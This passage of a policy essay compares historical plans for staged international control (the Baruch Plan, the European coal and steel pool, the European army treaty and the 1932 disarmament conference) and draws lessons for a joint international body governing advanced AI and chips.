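| 1 | The United States explains the basic theory during the talks | The United States, slightly | Countries ban the making and use of atomic weapons | Both, because neither can check that the other has stopped |
| 2 | The Authority surveys uranium everywhere and takes control of it | The Soviet Union, which admits inspectors while the United States keeps its bombs | Owners destroy their bombs within three months | The United States, which loses its counterweight to the Soviet army |
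| 3 | Plants pass to the Authority on a negotiated schedule | Mainly the Soviet Union, because the working plants are on American soil | Countries exchange scientific information | The United States, whose knowledge could help a secret Soviet programme |
| 4 | The United States stops making bombs, disposes of its stock and hands over its remaining know-how | The United States, if a secret Soviet programme has survived | Countries set up a detailed system of control | The United States, which has already given up its main bargaining asset |

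Zaidi and Dafoe describe the American order of steps as a hidden veto for the United States, which could learn about Soviet resources in the early steps and then withdraw, having given up very little. They associate this order with Baruch's plan, but Acheson and Lilienthal's consultants had already put the uranium survey first. The survey also formally applied to every country, so the United States would have had to reveal its own supplies, including a secret effort to buy up most of the world's high-grade ore.

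The Soviet Union would still have given up more than the United States under the same duty. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, observed that the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. The United States, he said, was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

Those secrets also protected the Soviet Union from attack. Several American generals favoured using force to stop it from getting the bomb, but American planners struggled to choose targets because they knew so little about the country. Inspectors who located mines and plants would have given the planners some of the information they lacked while the United States still had its bombs.

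Gromyko's order of steps would have left the United States partly exposed. The Americans could have made new weapons, because they would have kept their plants, their scientists and probably the fuel from the dismantled bombs. But they would have had no reliable way of knowing whether the Soviet Union was building bombs. The Soviet Union would also have had to trust that the United States had not hidden any. Even Truman did not know how many bombs his country had until 1947, when the small number shocked him.

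Each plan required the rival to give up its most important protection first. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would make most of its contribution in the last step, after it had received what it wanted. The Soviet Union had no guarantee that the United States would ever take that step, which is a simple form of the commitment problem.

### From the first vote to the Soviet test

The delegates first considered whether control was technically feasible, and a scientific committee reported on this in the autumn of 1946. On 29 October the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told the UN General Assembly that the Baruch Plan was a device for preserving the American monopoly.

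Soviet cables show that Molotov also saw a weakness in the Soviet position. According to the historian David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, Molotov told Stalin on 7 November that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals because they omitted international control. He suggested adding permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin agreed two days later.

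The two sides still did not agree. At the end of December, ten of the Commission's twelve members voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. According to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information office, the Soviet Union objected that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. The Soviet veto in the Security Council blocked the plan.

Soviet delegates made some concessions in 1947. They proposed that the control agency make certain decisions by majority vote, and they accepted periodic inspections of declared plants. But they would not let inspectors stay in a country permanently, and their proposals hardly dealt with hidden sites. They also pressed for the destruction of all finished and unfinished bombs. The Americans answered that the real danger was the fuel, because whoever kept it could build another bomb. The delegates could not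 agree on what "destruction" meant.

By May 1948 the Commission had reported a stalemate. That autumn the Soviet Union proposed that a treaty banning the bomb and a treaty on control take effect together. This would have narrowed the dispute over order, but the Soviet Union and the majority still disagreed about what control should involve. The Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* summarises a Soviet directive from November that called production quotas useless without a ban on the weapons.

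Neither side stopped its bomb programme during the talks. Stalin had launched a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech. In 1946 Soviet scientists were struggling to build their first experimental reactor, and drew on a translation of the American government's published account of its bomb project. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the talks ended that November.

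The American stockpile grew from about seven bombs in January 1946 to 13 at the end of 1947, 50 in 1948 and more than 100 in 1949. If the United States had agreed to give up a tenth of its bombs at each step, a step in 1949 would have removed more than 14 times as many bombs as a step in January 1946. Freezing bomb production on the day an agreement was signed would have prevented this growth, but Acheson's letter introducing the consultants' report explicitly left open when the United States would stop making bombs.

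### Why the talks failed

The order of steps was a central obstacle. In its first detailed attack on the plan, *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, asked why the United States could keep making bombs through most of the transition. Bernhard Bechhoefer, whose history of the negotiations Wu draws on, called the question of when the United States would give up its bombs perhaps the deepest difference between the two sides.

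The veto probably attracted more attention than it deserved. Time reported that delegates privately called Baruch's position on it unrealistic. Acheson and Wallace thought the veto hardly mattered, because if a major power broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, including by going to war. Bechhoefer thought Baruch had let the Soviet Union oppose the plan for the wrong reason, by turning a dispute about atomic control into one about the founding terms of the United Nations.

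The Soviet Union had reason to care about voting. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to its delegation, expected any controlling organisation to be American in practice, and the ten votes for the plan in December suggest that his concern was reasonable. A joint body can protect a member that has given up its weapons only if that member does not expect the body to side with its rival.

Inspection was a harder problem. Zaidi and Dafoe find it difficult to imagine a scheme that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's survival. This is the dilemma Coe and Vaynman describe. The order of steps made it worse, because inspections would have been less dangerous to the Soviet Union once the American bombs were gone. But if order had been the main Soviet concern, Soviet negotiators could have accepted thorough searches provided they began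 after disarmament. Instead, their proposals barely addressed hidden sites. Stalin also opposed foreign inspection missions, and openness might have weakened his hold on the country.

Stalin might have built the bomb whatever the Americans offered. Holloway thinks that Stalin's close attention to the talks does not show that he considered an agreement possible or desirable. Criticising the American plan and presenting a reasonable alternative also served to deny the United States political gains from its monopoly. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his.

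This is strong evidence, but it doesn't show what Stalin would have done if he had expected the Americans to disarm early, which they never offered to do. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the Truman administration had lost hope in the talks by mid-1946 and was continuing them for propaganda. Many officials wanted the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet army, and Baruch preferred no deal to one on weaker terms.

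Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the talks failed for several reasons, and that removing any one of them would probably not have changed the outcome. Bechhoefer, however, thought that American negotiators missed an opportunity in 1947 to explore the Soviet offer of majority voting and move the argument from the veto to the powers of the control agency. Wu reports an argument that the Soviet Union might have made a concession on inspectors if the United States had recognized its sphere of influence in Eastern Europe. The historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that Stalin's successors might have been more accommodating if he had died in the autumn of 1945.

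The opportunity Bechhoefer identified seems too small to have changed the outcome, because a majority vote on procedure would not have opened hidden sites or set a date for American disarmament. A settlement over Eastern Europe would have addressed more of the underlying conflict, but it is hard to see why it would have made Stalin abandon a programme he had already made a priority. His decision to build the bomb is therefore the best single explanation of the outcome, and the American order of steps gave him little reason to reconsider it.

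### What another order would have needed

Under a more balanced timetable, the United States could have stopped making bombs on the same day the Soviet Union stopped work on its reactor. It could then have dismantled one or two bombs each time the Soviet Union opened another group of sites, while the Authority took charge of the fuel. The most sensitive Soviet sites would have opened after the last American bombs were gone.

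This would have worked only if Stalin had been willing to do without the bomb as long as Truman did too. It would also have required the Americans to reveal how few bombs they had. Zaidi and Dafoe list this number among the secrets that could have helped the Soviet Union if disclosed. The Americans had only seven bombs, so even the first exchange would have revealed much about the size of their stockpile.

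An agreement would also have had to cover the Soviet army, or each American concession would have shifted the military balance toward the Soviet Union. Baruch had wanted to negotiate over all weapons, until James Byrnes, the secretary of state, told him to keep to atomic energy. Molotov called for general arms reductions that autumn. But nobody drew up a single schedule that reduced the Soviet army as the American atomic stockpile shrank.

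Finally, American leaders would have needed a better idea of how soon their monopoly would end. Bush and his colleague James Conant had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Groves usually said 20 years, and Truman believed him. A government that expected to lose its monopoly in four years would have had more reason to trade it away while it was still valuable, but also more reason to consider a preventive attack. Zaidi and Dafoe think credible intelligence about Soviet progress could have triggered a war.

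### What carries over to AI

Advanced chips are probably today's closest counterpart to uranium. Controlling them first would follow the logic of the 1946 plan, and modern proposals modelled on that plan face the same choice about what comes next. If a joint body inspects one country's data centres while a rival keeps its best AI systems, the inspected country may fear for its security, as the Soviet Union did. The dispute over bomb fuel also has a parallel, since deleting a model achieves little if its owner keeps the chips and knowledge needed to train another.

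The largest difference between atomic energy in 1946 and AI today is the number of parties that hold the technology. In 1946 only the United States had the atomic bomb, so the Soviet Union had nothing similar to give up. Several developers now have advanced AI systems, so rivals could hand over similar assets in the same step. That makes a balanced timetable easier to design, but more parties must accept it.

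AI is harder to transfer in other ways. Governments owned the early atomic programmes, while private companies develop most AI and already earn money from it. Companies can also keep copies of the models they hand over. Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that nuclear weapons add less to a country's security once it can reliably retaliate after an attack. They see no obvious point at which further advances in AI would stop being valuable. A country might therefore accept a limit on its bombs once it had enough to deter an attack, but it would find it harder to give up the last of its AI capability if it expected each new system to bring a further advantage.

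## Western Europe, 1950 to 1955: coal, steel and a common army

In May 1950, six months after the atomic talks ended, France proposed a joint body for coal and steel. French leaders wanted to ensure that West Germany, which then had no army, could never again arm alone. When the United States asked for German soldiers that September, France proposed a joint army as well. The coal and steel pool took over its members' powers in stages and lasted half a century. The joint army would have taken over most of its members' troops at once, but the French parliament stopped it in August 1954. Within nine months West Germany had joined NATO and accepted limits on the weapons it could make.

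### The coal and steel pool

Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, announced the first plan on 9 May 1950. According to the European Union's *Schuman Declaration May 1950*, he proposed placing all French and German coal and steel production under a common High Authority, which other European countries could join. He said this would make war between France and Germany "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". He chose coal and steel partly because the regions that produced them had long made munitions. He also wanted to start with one limited area because he did not think Europe could unite all at once.

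Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg joined the talks, and the six governments signed the *Treaty constituting the European Coal and Steel Community* on 18 April 1951. It banned customs duties and quotas on coal and steel traded between members, subsidies to the two industries, and cartels that divided markets. But the mines and steelworks stayed with their owners rather than passing to the High Authority, whereas the authority planned for atomic energy in 1946 would have owned every dangerous plant.

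The High Authority had nine members, with no more than two from any country, and they could not take instructions from governments. They decided by majority vote, and their decisions bound firms and governments. The treaty's economic articles (reproduced in English by the European history archive CVCE, 1997) allowed them to demand information from firms, check it on site and fine a firm up to 1% of its annual turnover for lying. They could tax coal and steel production, lend money for new plants and, if an investment depended on banned subsidies, bar the firm from using outside money for it. In a slump, they could set production quotas if a council of national ministers agreed.

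The Council's voting rules protected the large producers. When a measure needed the Council's agreement, it normally had to win a majority of the six governments, including at least one whose country produced a fifth or more of the Community's coal and steel by value. In practice this meant France or West Germany. The smaller members could not pass a measure that both countries opposed, but either country could be outvoted by the other and three smaller members. A country with 40% of production counted for no more than one with 25%, so the two had little reason to race each other to expand production, which votes in proportion to production would have rewarded.

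All members of the European Coal and Steel Community formally gave up the same powers, but West Germany gave up less than it seemed to. An International Ruhr Authority, set up by the occupying powers, already decided how much of the region's coal and steel West Germany had to export. The Community replaced these controls on Germany alone with rules for every member. France gave up its right to protect its steelmakers, along with some control over German industry that it would probably have lost within a few years anyway.

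Bargaining theory helps explain why both sides could accept this. France expected to weaken relative to Germany, and a German promise of future restraint would have been hard to believe. A shared authority made that promise somewhat more credible, and France could still offer to give up Allied controls in exchange.

### A handover in steps

The six governments set out the timetable in a separate agreement, the *Convention containing the Transitional Provisions*. During a preparatory period, the High Authority would mainly collect information and consult governments, firms and workers. It would then open a common market, first for coal and soon afterwards for steel. Special measures would protect weak producers for the next five years.

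| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 1952 | The High Authority starts work. It can collect and check information from firms and, in a severe shortage, share out coal and steel |
| February 1953 | The common market opens for coal and iron ore, and the High Authority takes over its other powers for them |
| May 1953 | The common market opens for steel |
| February 1958 | The transition period ends |

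Governments kept each power until the High Authority told them it was ready to take over. The Authority had six months to prepare the coal market, and could have more time only if the Council agreed. The body receiving the powers therefore had much of the control over the pace of the transfer. Under the American atomic plan, by contrast, the United States, which had the most to give up, would have had a large say in when the conditions for giving it up were met.

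The drafters also tried to prevent a rush before the handover. The limit on financing subsidised investments exempted only projects that firms had ordered before 1 March 1951, seven weeks before the signing. The High Authority could also apply its merger rules to deals made between the signing and the treaty's entry into force, if it proved that firms had made them to escape those rules. A treaty on AI could treat chip orders and large training runs the same way.

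Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg could keep their low tariffs on a limited amount of imported steel, and Luxembourg's railways got exceptions to the transport rules. These concessions slowed the handover for the countries that needed more time to adjust. They were fairly safe because a country that kept a tariff for a few more years gained no military advantage over its neighbours, whereas an AI developer that kept its chips for that long might gain a great deal.

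### Whether the pool limited German arms

The French prime minister, René Pleven, told parliament in October 1950 that the Schuman Plan would guarantee that Western European coal and steel could not be used for aggression. The treaty contains no such guarantee. Its articles on production, investment and shortages do not mention arms, and one of the High Authority's main tasks was to help the industries expand. A German arms manufacturer could have bought French steel on the same terms as a French manufacturer.

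The High Authority's strongest power applied only in a serious shortage. The Council could then decide unanimously how to share out coal and steel. If it could not agree, the High Authority would divide the supply among the member countries according to their consumption and exports, wherever it was produced. So in a shortage, a German government preparing for war could not lawfully have kept all the output of the Ruhr. But each government would distribute its country's share at home, so the High Authority could not have made Germany use its steel for tractors rather than tanks.

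The High Authority also could not have stopped Germany from taking back control by force, because the mines and mills were on German soil and it had no police or soldiers. West Germany would have lost customers and suppliers by leaving, and the potential loss probably grew as firms built their business around the common market. That might deter a government that cared about prosperity, but it would be less likely to deter one that had already decided on war.

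The other governments would probably have noticed if German steel had started to go into weapons, because the High Authority collected production figures and could require firms to submit their investment plans in advance. It had to keep individual firms' business secrets, but it could publish other data that governments found useful. This visibility may have been the pool's most important contribution to security. Requests for steel statistics were an ordinary part of running a market, so they were less likely to alarm a country than inspectors looking for a secret arms programme.

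The 1952 treaty for a European army added a ban on making arms without a licence, so its drafters evidently thought the coal and steel pool was not enough. The occupying powers were also still restricting West German arms production, so nobody could see what the pool would have achieved on its own. It seems to have worked mainly by increasing trade and giving the six governments practice in running a joint institution. They trusted its court and parliamentary assembly enough to plan on using both for the army.

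### The Pleven Plan

Schuman's plan was less than two months old when North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950. Many people in Western Europe feared that the Soviet Union might attack divided Germany in a similar way. NATO thought it needed 54 divisions to defend Western Europe, while the three Western powers occupying Germany had fewer than ten available there (Lak 2018, *How to Deal with the German Menace*). In September Dean Acheson, by then US secretary of state, proposed to rearm West Germany and bring it into NATO.

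The proposal alarmed the French and threatened the coal and steel talks. According to CVCE's *The plan for an EDC*, Jean Monnet, the French planning official behind Schuman's proposal, worried that the Germans would lose interest in the pool or demand better terms once they saw how much the West needed them. Monnet suggested that France propose a European army, and Pleven took the idea to parliament on 24 October.

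In *Statement by René Pleven on the establishment of a European army*, Pleven (1950) explained that his government had wanted people to get used to a European community through coal and steel before it raised the far more delicate question of defence, but that world events had left it no choice. The Korean War and pressure from the United States upset France's plan within six months.

Pleven ruled out any plan that would lead to a German army, "whether immediately or eventually". Under his plan, Germany would have no defence ministry or divisions of its own. Each country's soldiers would join the European army in the smallest possible units, under a European defence minister. Lak puts the largest purely German unit at a battalion of about 1,000 men.

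Countries that already had armies would keep command of any troops they had not yet put into the European force. Pleven expected each country to add men gradually over a transitional period, in proportions set by a council of ministers. The European minister could also lend a member back some of its own troops for purposes other than common defence. That would have been useful to France, which was fighting a colonial war in Indochina.

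This transfer was unequal. West Germany had no soldiers to hand over, so it would give up the right to raise its own army from the first day. France would hand over part of its existing army in stages. An AI agreement would be unequal in much the same way if it barred the countries that are behind from training advanced models except through the joint body, while the leaders transferred their chips over several years. The leaders might find this reassuring, but the others would have little reason to sign unless they got something else in return.

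### How the treaty became more equal

West Germany wanted to regain sovereignty, and Lak describes the army as an opportunity to do so. The Western powers agreed to end the occupation once all six countries had ratified the treaty. That gave West Germany a reason to join, but it also made German negotiators unlikely to accept second-class membership.

The talks began in February 1951, with the Dutch attending only as observers at first. Military experts objected to very small units because soldiers who spoke different languages would find it hard to fight together. They wanted national units of 13,000 to 16,000 men, which the French opposed. In July Dwight Eisenhower, then NATO's supreme commander, suggested calling these units "groupements" instead of divisions. Their size would stay the same, but France found the word easier to accept.

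The six governments signed the treaty for a European Defence Community on 27 May 1952. The main changes appear in the U.S. Senate's *European Defense Community Treaty* (1952), an unofficial English translation.

| | Pleven's plan, 1950 | Treaty, 1952 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the army | 100,000 men | 40 national units of about 13,000, or roughly 520,000 men |
| German soldiers | Only in the European army, in very small units | Only in the European army, in units the size of a division |
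| Soldiers of countries with armies | Join gradually, while the rest stay under national command | Those in the first group of forces join at once, and countries may keep others only for overseas territories and a few special duties |
| Leadership | One European defence minister | Nine commissioners, who need the governments' unanimous consent for many important decisions |
| Arms production | A common programme under the minister | Banned in every member country without a licence |

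By its own terms, the treaty did not discriminate between members. Existing units assigned to the first group of forces would come under the Community's authority as soon as the treaty took effect. Officials would then have up to 18 months to organise the forces, unless the governments unanimously allowed more time. Legally, this was close to an immediate transfer, although troops would move to their new commands only when both troops and commands were ready. The treaty was to last 50 years and had no article on leaving.

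Some rules that applied to every member would have affected some members more than others. For example, the commissioners could license the most sensitive weapons in "strategically exposed areas" only if all the governments agreed. Everyone understood that these areas included West Germany, but the treaty did not name them, so it kept a restriction on Germany without appearing to single it out.

Other rules would have been hard on France. Its voting weight would eventually depend on the average of its share of the money and its share of the men in the European force. Suppose that France and West Germany each supplied 30% of both, and France then withdrew a third of its men for a colonial war. France's share of the men would fall to about 22% and its voting weight from 30% to 26%, while Germany's share of the men would rise to 33% and its voting weight to nearly 32%. France would also need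 the consent of NATO's supreme commander, an American general, to move those troops.

The arms rules would have applied to France too. A French firm would have needed a licence to make tanks, warplanes or ammunition, or even to research atomic weapons. Inspectors could have checked the firm's records, and illegal production could have led to fines of up to 50 times the value of the goods. The members would accept limits on Germany only if France accepted many of the same limits.

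### The vote in Paris

Four of the six countries ratified the treaty. The two chambers of the West German parliament approved it in March and May 1953, followed by the Netherlands in July, Belgium in November and Luxembourg in April 1954 (Fabbrini, Goulard and colleagues, *Getting Serious about European Defence Integration*, 2025). Italy had not voted. In December 1953 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had warned that failure would force an "agonizing reappraisal" of American foreign policy.

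French governments waited more than two years after the signing before asking parliament to decide on the treaty. In August 1954 the new prime minister, Pierre Mendès France, made a last attempt to soften it. He asked the other five governments to let members veto the commissioners' decisions for the first eight years and to integrate only the troops stationed in the forward zone, mainly in Germany. These changes would have made the treaty somewhat more gradual and less equal, as Pleven's plan had been. The others refused, partly because four of them had already ratified the more equal version.

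On 30 August the National Assembly voted by 319 to 264 to postpone the debate indefinitely. This defeated the treaty, although the Assembly never voted on its substance. Fabbrini (2024), in *European Defense Integration after Trump's Re-Election*, argues that the treaty could still take effect if France and Italy ratified it, because the other four never withdrew their approval.

If 28 of the deputies who voted for postponement had voted against it, the motion would have failed. With a margin that small, any one of several causes could have decided the vote.

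Opponents disliked giving up control of the French army, but they did not reject every supranational body. The same Assembly had approved the coal and steel treaty in December 1951. An army was more central to the state than coal and steel, and the army treaty would also have put Germans back in uniform. For some deputies that was reason enough to vote against it, however well it controlled the German troops. Lak cites polls in which 64% of the French public favoured European unity, while 57% saw the arming of German troops as a threat.

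Pleven had invited the British to help plan the army, but they stayed out. Their absence made matters worse because it would have left France in the army with a recovering Germany and four weaker partners. CVCE's *The draft EDC Treaty (1952)* records that Britain signed a cooperation agreement with the planned Community on 13 April 1954. The agreement came only four months before the vote and did not make Britain a member. Fabbrini and colleagues report that French opponents also feared American domination of the army and a weaker relationship with Britain.

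The war in Indochina tied down many of the professional soldiers France needed to match Germany in Europe. France lost the battle of Dien Bien Phu in May 1954 and agreed to a ceasefire in July. By the time of the vote, the need for troops in Asia was falling, so the war explains more of the earlier delay than of the final decision. The defeat may still have made deputies less willing to give up the national army.

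Fabbrini and colleagues also point out that a Soviet attack seemed less likely after Stalin's death in March 1953 than it had in 1951. A weaker sense of threat cannot explain the result alone, because all four ratifications came after he died. It probably mattered more in France, where the treaty had less support from the start.

The delay let several of these problems accumulate. In the summer of 1952, Stalin was still alive, the fighting in Korea was still going on, and Dien Bien Phu was two years away. But the Assembly would have been no friendlier to the army if it had voted then. The elections of June 1951 had already weakened the pro-European parties and strengthened the Gaullists, who opposed the army, as did the Communists. Governments postponed the vote largely because they doubted they could win it, so the opposition that later seemed to result from the delay was partly its cause.

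The most convincing explanation is that the treaty required France to give up too much to control Germany. Pleven's original plan would have required fewer concessions from France, but it would have left Germany visibly unequal. The treaty treated Germany more equally, which made it acceptable to the West German government but required France to concede more. Four years of delay and a weaker Soviet threat then made it easier for French deputies to reject the treaty.

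### The settlement of 1954 and 1955

In early October 1954, only five weeks after the vote, the governments agreed in London on the outline of a replacement, and they signed the final texts in Paris later that month. They enlarged a 1948 defence pact between Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg to include West Germany and Italy, and called it Western European Union. West Germany would also join NATO and regain most of its sovereignty.

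France kept its own army. West Germany would have one too, limited to 12 divisions, the ceiling set in the plans for the European army, and its combat forces would serve under NATO command. Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, promised that his country would not make atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. West Germany also agreed not to make certain other weapons, including long-range missiles and strategic bombers, unless NATO's supreme commander asked for them and two thirds of the new Union's council agreed. An agency of the Union would check that members kept to the limits on arms held on the European mainland.

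Britain promised to keep four divisions and a tactical air force on the continent, and not to withdraw them against the wishes of most of its partners, except in an overseas emergency or a severe financial crisis. The United States also said it would keep troops in Europe. By 1953 it had about 250,000 in West Germany, roughly three times as many as in 1950, which made its promise easier to believe than a new commitment would have been.

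The French Assembly narrowly approved the settlement at the end of December. The same deputies who had refused a European army in August had now accepted a German national army, the outcome Pleven had set out to prevent. They may have preferred the new terms because France kept its army and Britain was now committed. They may also have concluded that the Americans and British would rearm Germany whatever France did. The vote does not show which reason mattered more.

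West Germany joined NATO in May 1955 and began to build its army later that year. It has never used that army to threaten its neighbours. The arms limits probably contributed to this, but so did NATO's integrated command, American troops on German soil, West German democracy and the shared fear of the Soviet Union. We cannot tell from this case how much each factor contributed.

The 1954 negotiators needed only weeks, partly because they could borrow troop ceilings and lists of restricted weapons from the failed treaty. Governments that try to create a joint body for AI might likewise agree in advance on how to count chips and which training runs to restrict. If the full transfer failed, they could use the same definitions in a narrower agreement.

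### Allies under American protection

The coal and steel pool succeeded with a staged transfer of control, while the common army failed with a more immediate one. Speed alone does not explain the difference, because parliaments find it much easier to share control of coal than of soldiers. A slower army treaty might have failed too. Mendès France's request for an eight-year veto comes closest to testing this, but the other governments rejected it before the Assembly could vote on it.

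The dates also distinguish a slow transition from a slow start. The coal and steel pool had a five-year transition, but it started work 27 months after Schuman's speech. The common army would have passed to the Community almost at once, but it still did not exist nearly four years after Pleven's speech. If members insist on settling every detail before they give anything up, an immediate transfer can therefore leave more time for support to fade than a staged one. A small first step taken early avoids part of this problem, although even 27 months would be a long wait at the pace of AI development.

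The staged approach did not get the harder step approved. Pleven had hoped that experience with coal and steel would make a common army acceptable, but the pool's common market had been open for only 18 months when the Assembly voted. Perhaps the members needed more time to learn to trust each other. Success with coal may also have been weak evidence that they could share an army, just as a good record in sharing AI safety research might be weak evidence that a government will give up its best model.

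The largest difference from AI is that all six countries relied on the United States for protection. It could defend France if Germany broke its promises, and could defend Germany against the Soviet Union while Germany had few weapons of its own. This largely solved the commitment problem, because the United States was strong enough to enforce the agreement and had good reasons to want it to last.

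No country could do the same for the United States and China. Each is the main danger the other would want protection from, and neither would trust the other's allies to enforce the rules. The members of the coal and steel pool shared an enemy, whereas the two leading AI powers would have to cooperate against a danger from the technology itself. West Germany also had an unusual reason to accept limits, because it was under occupation and could regain its sovereignty by agreeing. A country that already has full sovereignty and advanced AI would expect much more in return.

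The European case is a closer guide to a joint body of American allies. The United States might protect members that pooled their AI projects and agreed not to build certain systems alone, much as it protected Western Europe. But it did not join either European community or submit its own weapons to their rules. If it did the same with AI, the agreement could reduce competition among its allies while the United States, which has the most capable systems, kept racing.

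## Two comparison cases: the disarmament conference of 1932 to 1934 and the multilateral nuclear force

The coal and steel pool and the settlement of 1954 both had American power behind them, so we cannot learn from them how rivals manage without a protector. France and Germany had no protector at the World Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva in February 1932. The multilateral nuclear force, NATO's plan in the early 1960s for a nuclear fleet with crews of mixed nationality, is the opposite case, because the United States was the protector and also owned the weapons.

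### France's offer to the League

The 1919 Treaty of Versailles had limited Germany to an army of 100,000 men and denied it tanks, heavy guns and military aircraft. France kept all of these weapons. It had also given up its demand to occupy the Rhineland permanently, because Britain and the United States promised to defend it against a German attack. The US Senate did not ratify that promise, and Britain then withdrew its own. France arrived at the Geneva conference insisting that it would disarm only if the British and Americans offered it more security (Davies 2004, *France and the World Disarmament Conference of 1932-34*).

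On 5 February 1932 the French war minister, André Tardieu, proposed giving the League of Nations, the predecessor of the United Nations, its own armed forces. The League's *Proposals of the French Delegation* (1932) left the exact weight limits for experts to set.

| Weapon | Who would hold it | On what terms |
|---|---|---|
| Heaviest bombers | The League | The League chooses their bases and organises their command |
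| Medium bombers | Their present owners | League inspectors watch them permanently, and owners must lend them for action against an aggressor |
| Lighter military aircraft | Their present owners | None |
| Long-range artillery, large warships and large submarines | Their present owners | Owners must lend them for action against an aggressor |

Only the heaviest bombers would have changed hands. France would have kept the other weapons on its own soil, with its own crews, and could have used them freely as soon as an enemy bombed it in breach of the rules. The Treaty of Versailles allowed Germany a few large warships but no bombers or submarines, so Germany had little to lend. France still wanted the treaty's limits to be permanent. The German delegates called the plan "a beautiful fable lacking a moral", according to Time's *Arms for Disarmament*.

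Some of the French planners did not believe in it either. Davies found that one of them, Louis Aubert, privately called the idea of common action against aggressors "unreal" and valued it as a way to win over public opinion. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay that draws on Waqar Zaidi's history of the period, observes that many plans for global forces relied on particular countries' forces, notably the proposer's own, under an international flag.

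### Airliners that could become bombers

The French also wanted to put large civil aircraft under international ownership, because a country could arm an airliner and use it as a bomber. If states limited only their bombers, each air force would still have to keep up with the growth of its neighbours' airlines. A joint body that took over government AI projects but left equally capable commercial ones alone would leave the same gap.

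The League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (1932) describes a transfer in which each state would buy its large airliners from their owners and pass them to an international union, which would count their value towards the state's entrance fee. Companies with directors and pilots from several countries would fly the routes. The League could requisition the aircraft at any time, and governments would promise never to seize them.

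But the airfields would remain national property, and the union would divide orders for new aircraft among the members' factories. A government preparing for war could therefore have broken its promise, seized the airliners on its runways and ordered its factories to build more. Dividing the orders made the plan fairer to the members but also preserved their ability to leave it.

British and American voters were unwilling to take on new military commitments, and the conference returned to an earlier draft treaty. It never reached the point of transferring anything to the League.

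### The trial period

Germany walked out of the conference in July 1932 because the other powers would not recognise its right to equality. In November Joseph Paul-Boncour, the new French war minister, offered a more equal plan. Continental countries would keep short-service armies without powerful guns or tanks, and lend the League small professional units that had them. Each country would store its remaining heavy weapons under international supervision. The League of Nations' *Memorandum by the French Delegation* (1932) stated that the plan could "only be carried out by stages", with experience of each stage justifying the next.

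Davies takes this offer more seriously than Tardieu's, partly because Paul-Boncour pursued it despite fierce objections from French generals. But the German delegates were absent when he presented it, and the British and American governments did not see how much France had conceded.

The Germans returned after Britain, France and the United States promised them equality within a system that would give every nation security. The conference met again on 31 January 1933, the day after Hitler became chancellor. In March the British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, proposed armies of 200,000 men each for France and Germany, and equality in weapons within five years. Édouard Daladier, the French prime minister, essentially agreed in June, on condition that inspectors spend four years testing the system of supervision before France reduced its forces. The British and Americans accepted this in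 September.

Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, presented the revised timetable on 14 October. The US Naval Institute's *Germany Quits League and Arms Conference* sets out its two stages:

- For about four years, the continental powers would turn their armies into short-service militias and inspections would begin. Germany could double its army to 200,000 men and add some weapons for them.
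- For the next four years, if the inspections had worked, the armed states would make their reductions and abolish certain weapons. By the end, every country would be allowed the same types of arms.

France had good reason to want a test, since Germany had evaded the Versailles limits for a decade. Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state, argued in a State Department telegram, *The Secretary of State to the Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis)* (1933), that a few years of peaceful conduct would restore other countries' trust in Germany. He also ruled out any equality that Germany reached by rearming.

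But as in the Baruch Plan, the better-armed side would have made its main concession last, and Germany could not be sure that France would ever reduce its forces. French governments between the wars lasted nine months on average, so a four-year trial would have outlasted about five of them. Daladier's government fell ten days after Simon's speech. Britain's support was also weaker than it looked. In November Simon told Parliament that several states had suggested the timetable and that Britain had never pledged itself to a "probationary period", a phrase he rejected (Hansard (1933)).

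The length of the trial was still negotiable. According to Papers Past's *Equality of Arms for Europe*, a newspaper report of the speech, Simon said some governments wanted a first stage shorter than four years. A month earlier, Papers Past's *Disarmament Problem* had reported that France might compromise on this too. Germany instead left the conference and the League on the day Simon spoke.

### Cause or pretext

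Early accounts blamed the delay for the conference's failure. John Wheeler-Bennett, who published a history of the conference in 1934, thought Britain had wrecked it by accepting the French changes. Major-General Arthur Temperley, a British delegate, compared the trial period to releasing a convict on parole, and doubted that any German government with growing strength and self-respect would have accepted it. The German delegate had demanded "full and immediate" equality after Simon's speech, so Germany at least officially objected to waiting.

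The American ambassador in Berlin suspected other motives. Dodd (1933), in *The Ambassador in Germany (Dodd) to the Secretary of State*, reported that carefully prepared manifestos followed the announcement and that Hitler probably wanted to divert attention from trouble at home. Hitler also called a national vote on his policy the same day. The preparation is weaker evidence of a pretext than it seems, because the Germans had known the French terms for weeks and could have prepared to leave in case Simon endorsed them. The German ministers' next demands are more revealing. The foreign minister, Konstantin von Neurath, claimed the right to unlimited quantities of every weapon that a treaty did not restrict.

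Germany had also begun to rearm long before anyone proposed a trial. French intelligence knew that Germany was training pilots in the Soviet Union and secretly acquiring forbidden weapons. According to the publisher's summary of *German Rearmament and the West, 1932-1933* (Bennett 1979), Bennett's research on German military plans undermines the idea that Hitler's rise was a radical break. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Germany rejects disarmament and international cooperation* states that Hitler meant to build an empire by war, which required rapid military expansion.

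Davies regards the trial plan as the largest concession any great power made at the conference. He thinks that after Chancellor Heinrich Brüning lost office in May 1932, Germany was unlikely to accept any agreement that did not let it rearm at once.

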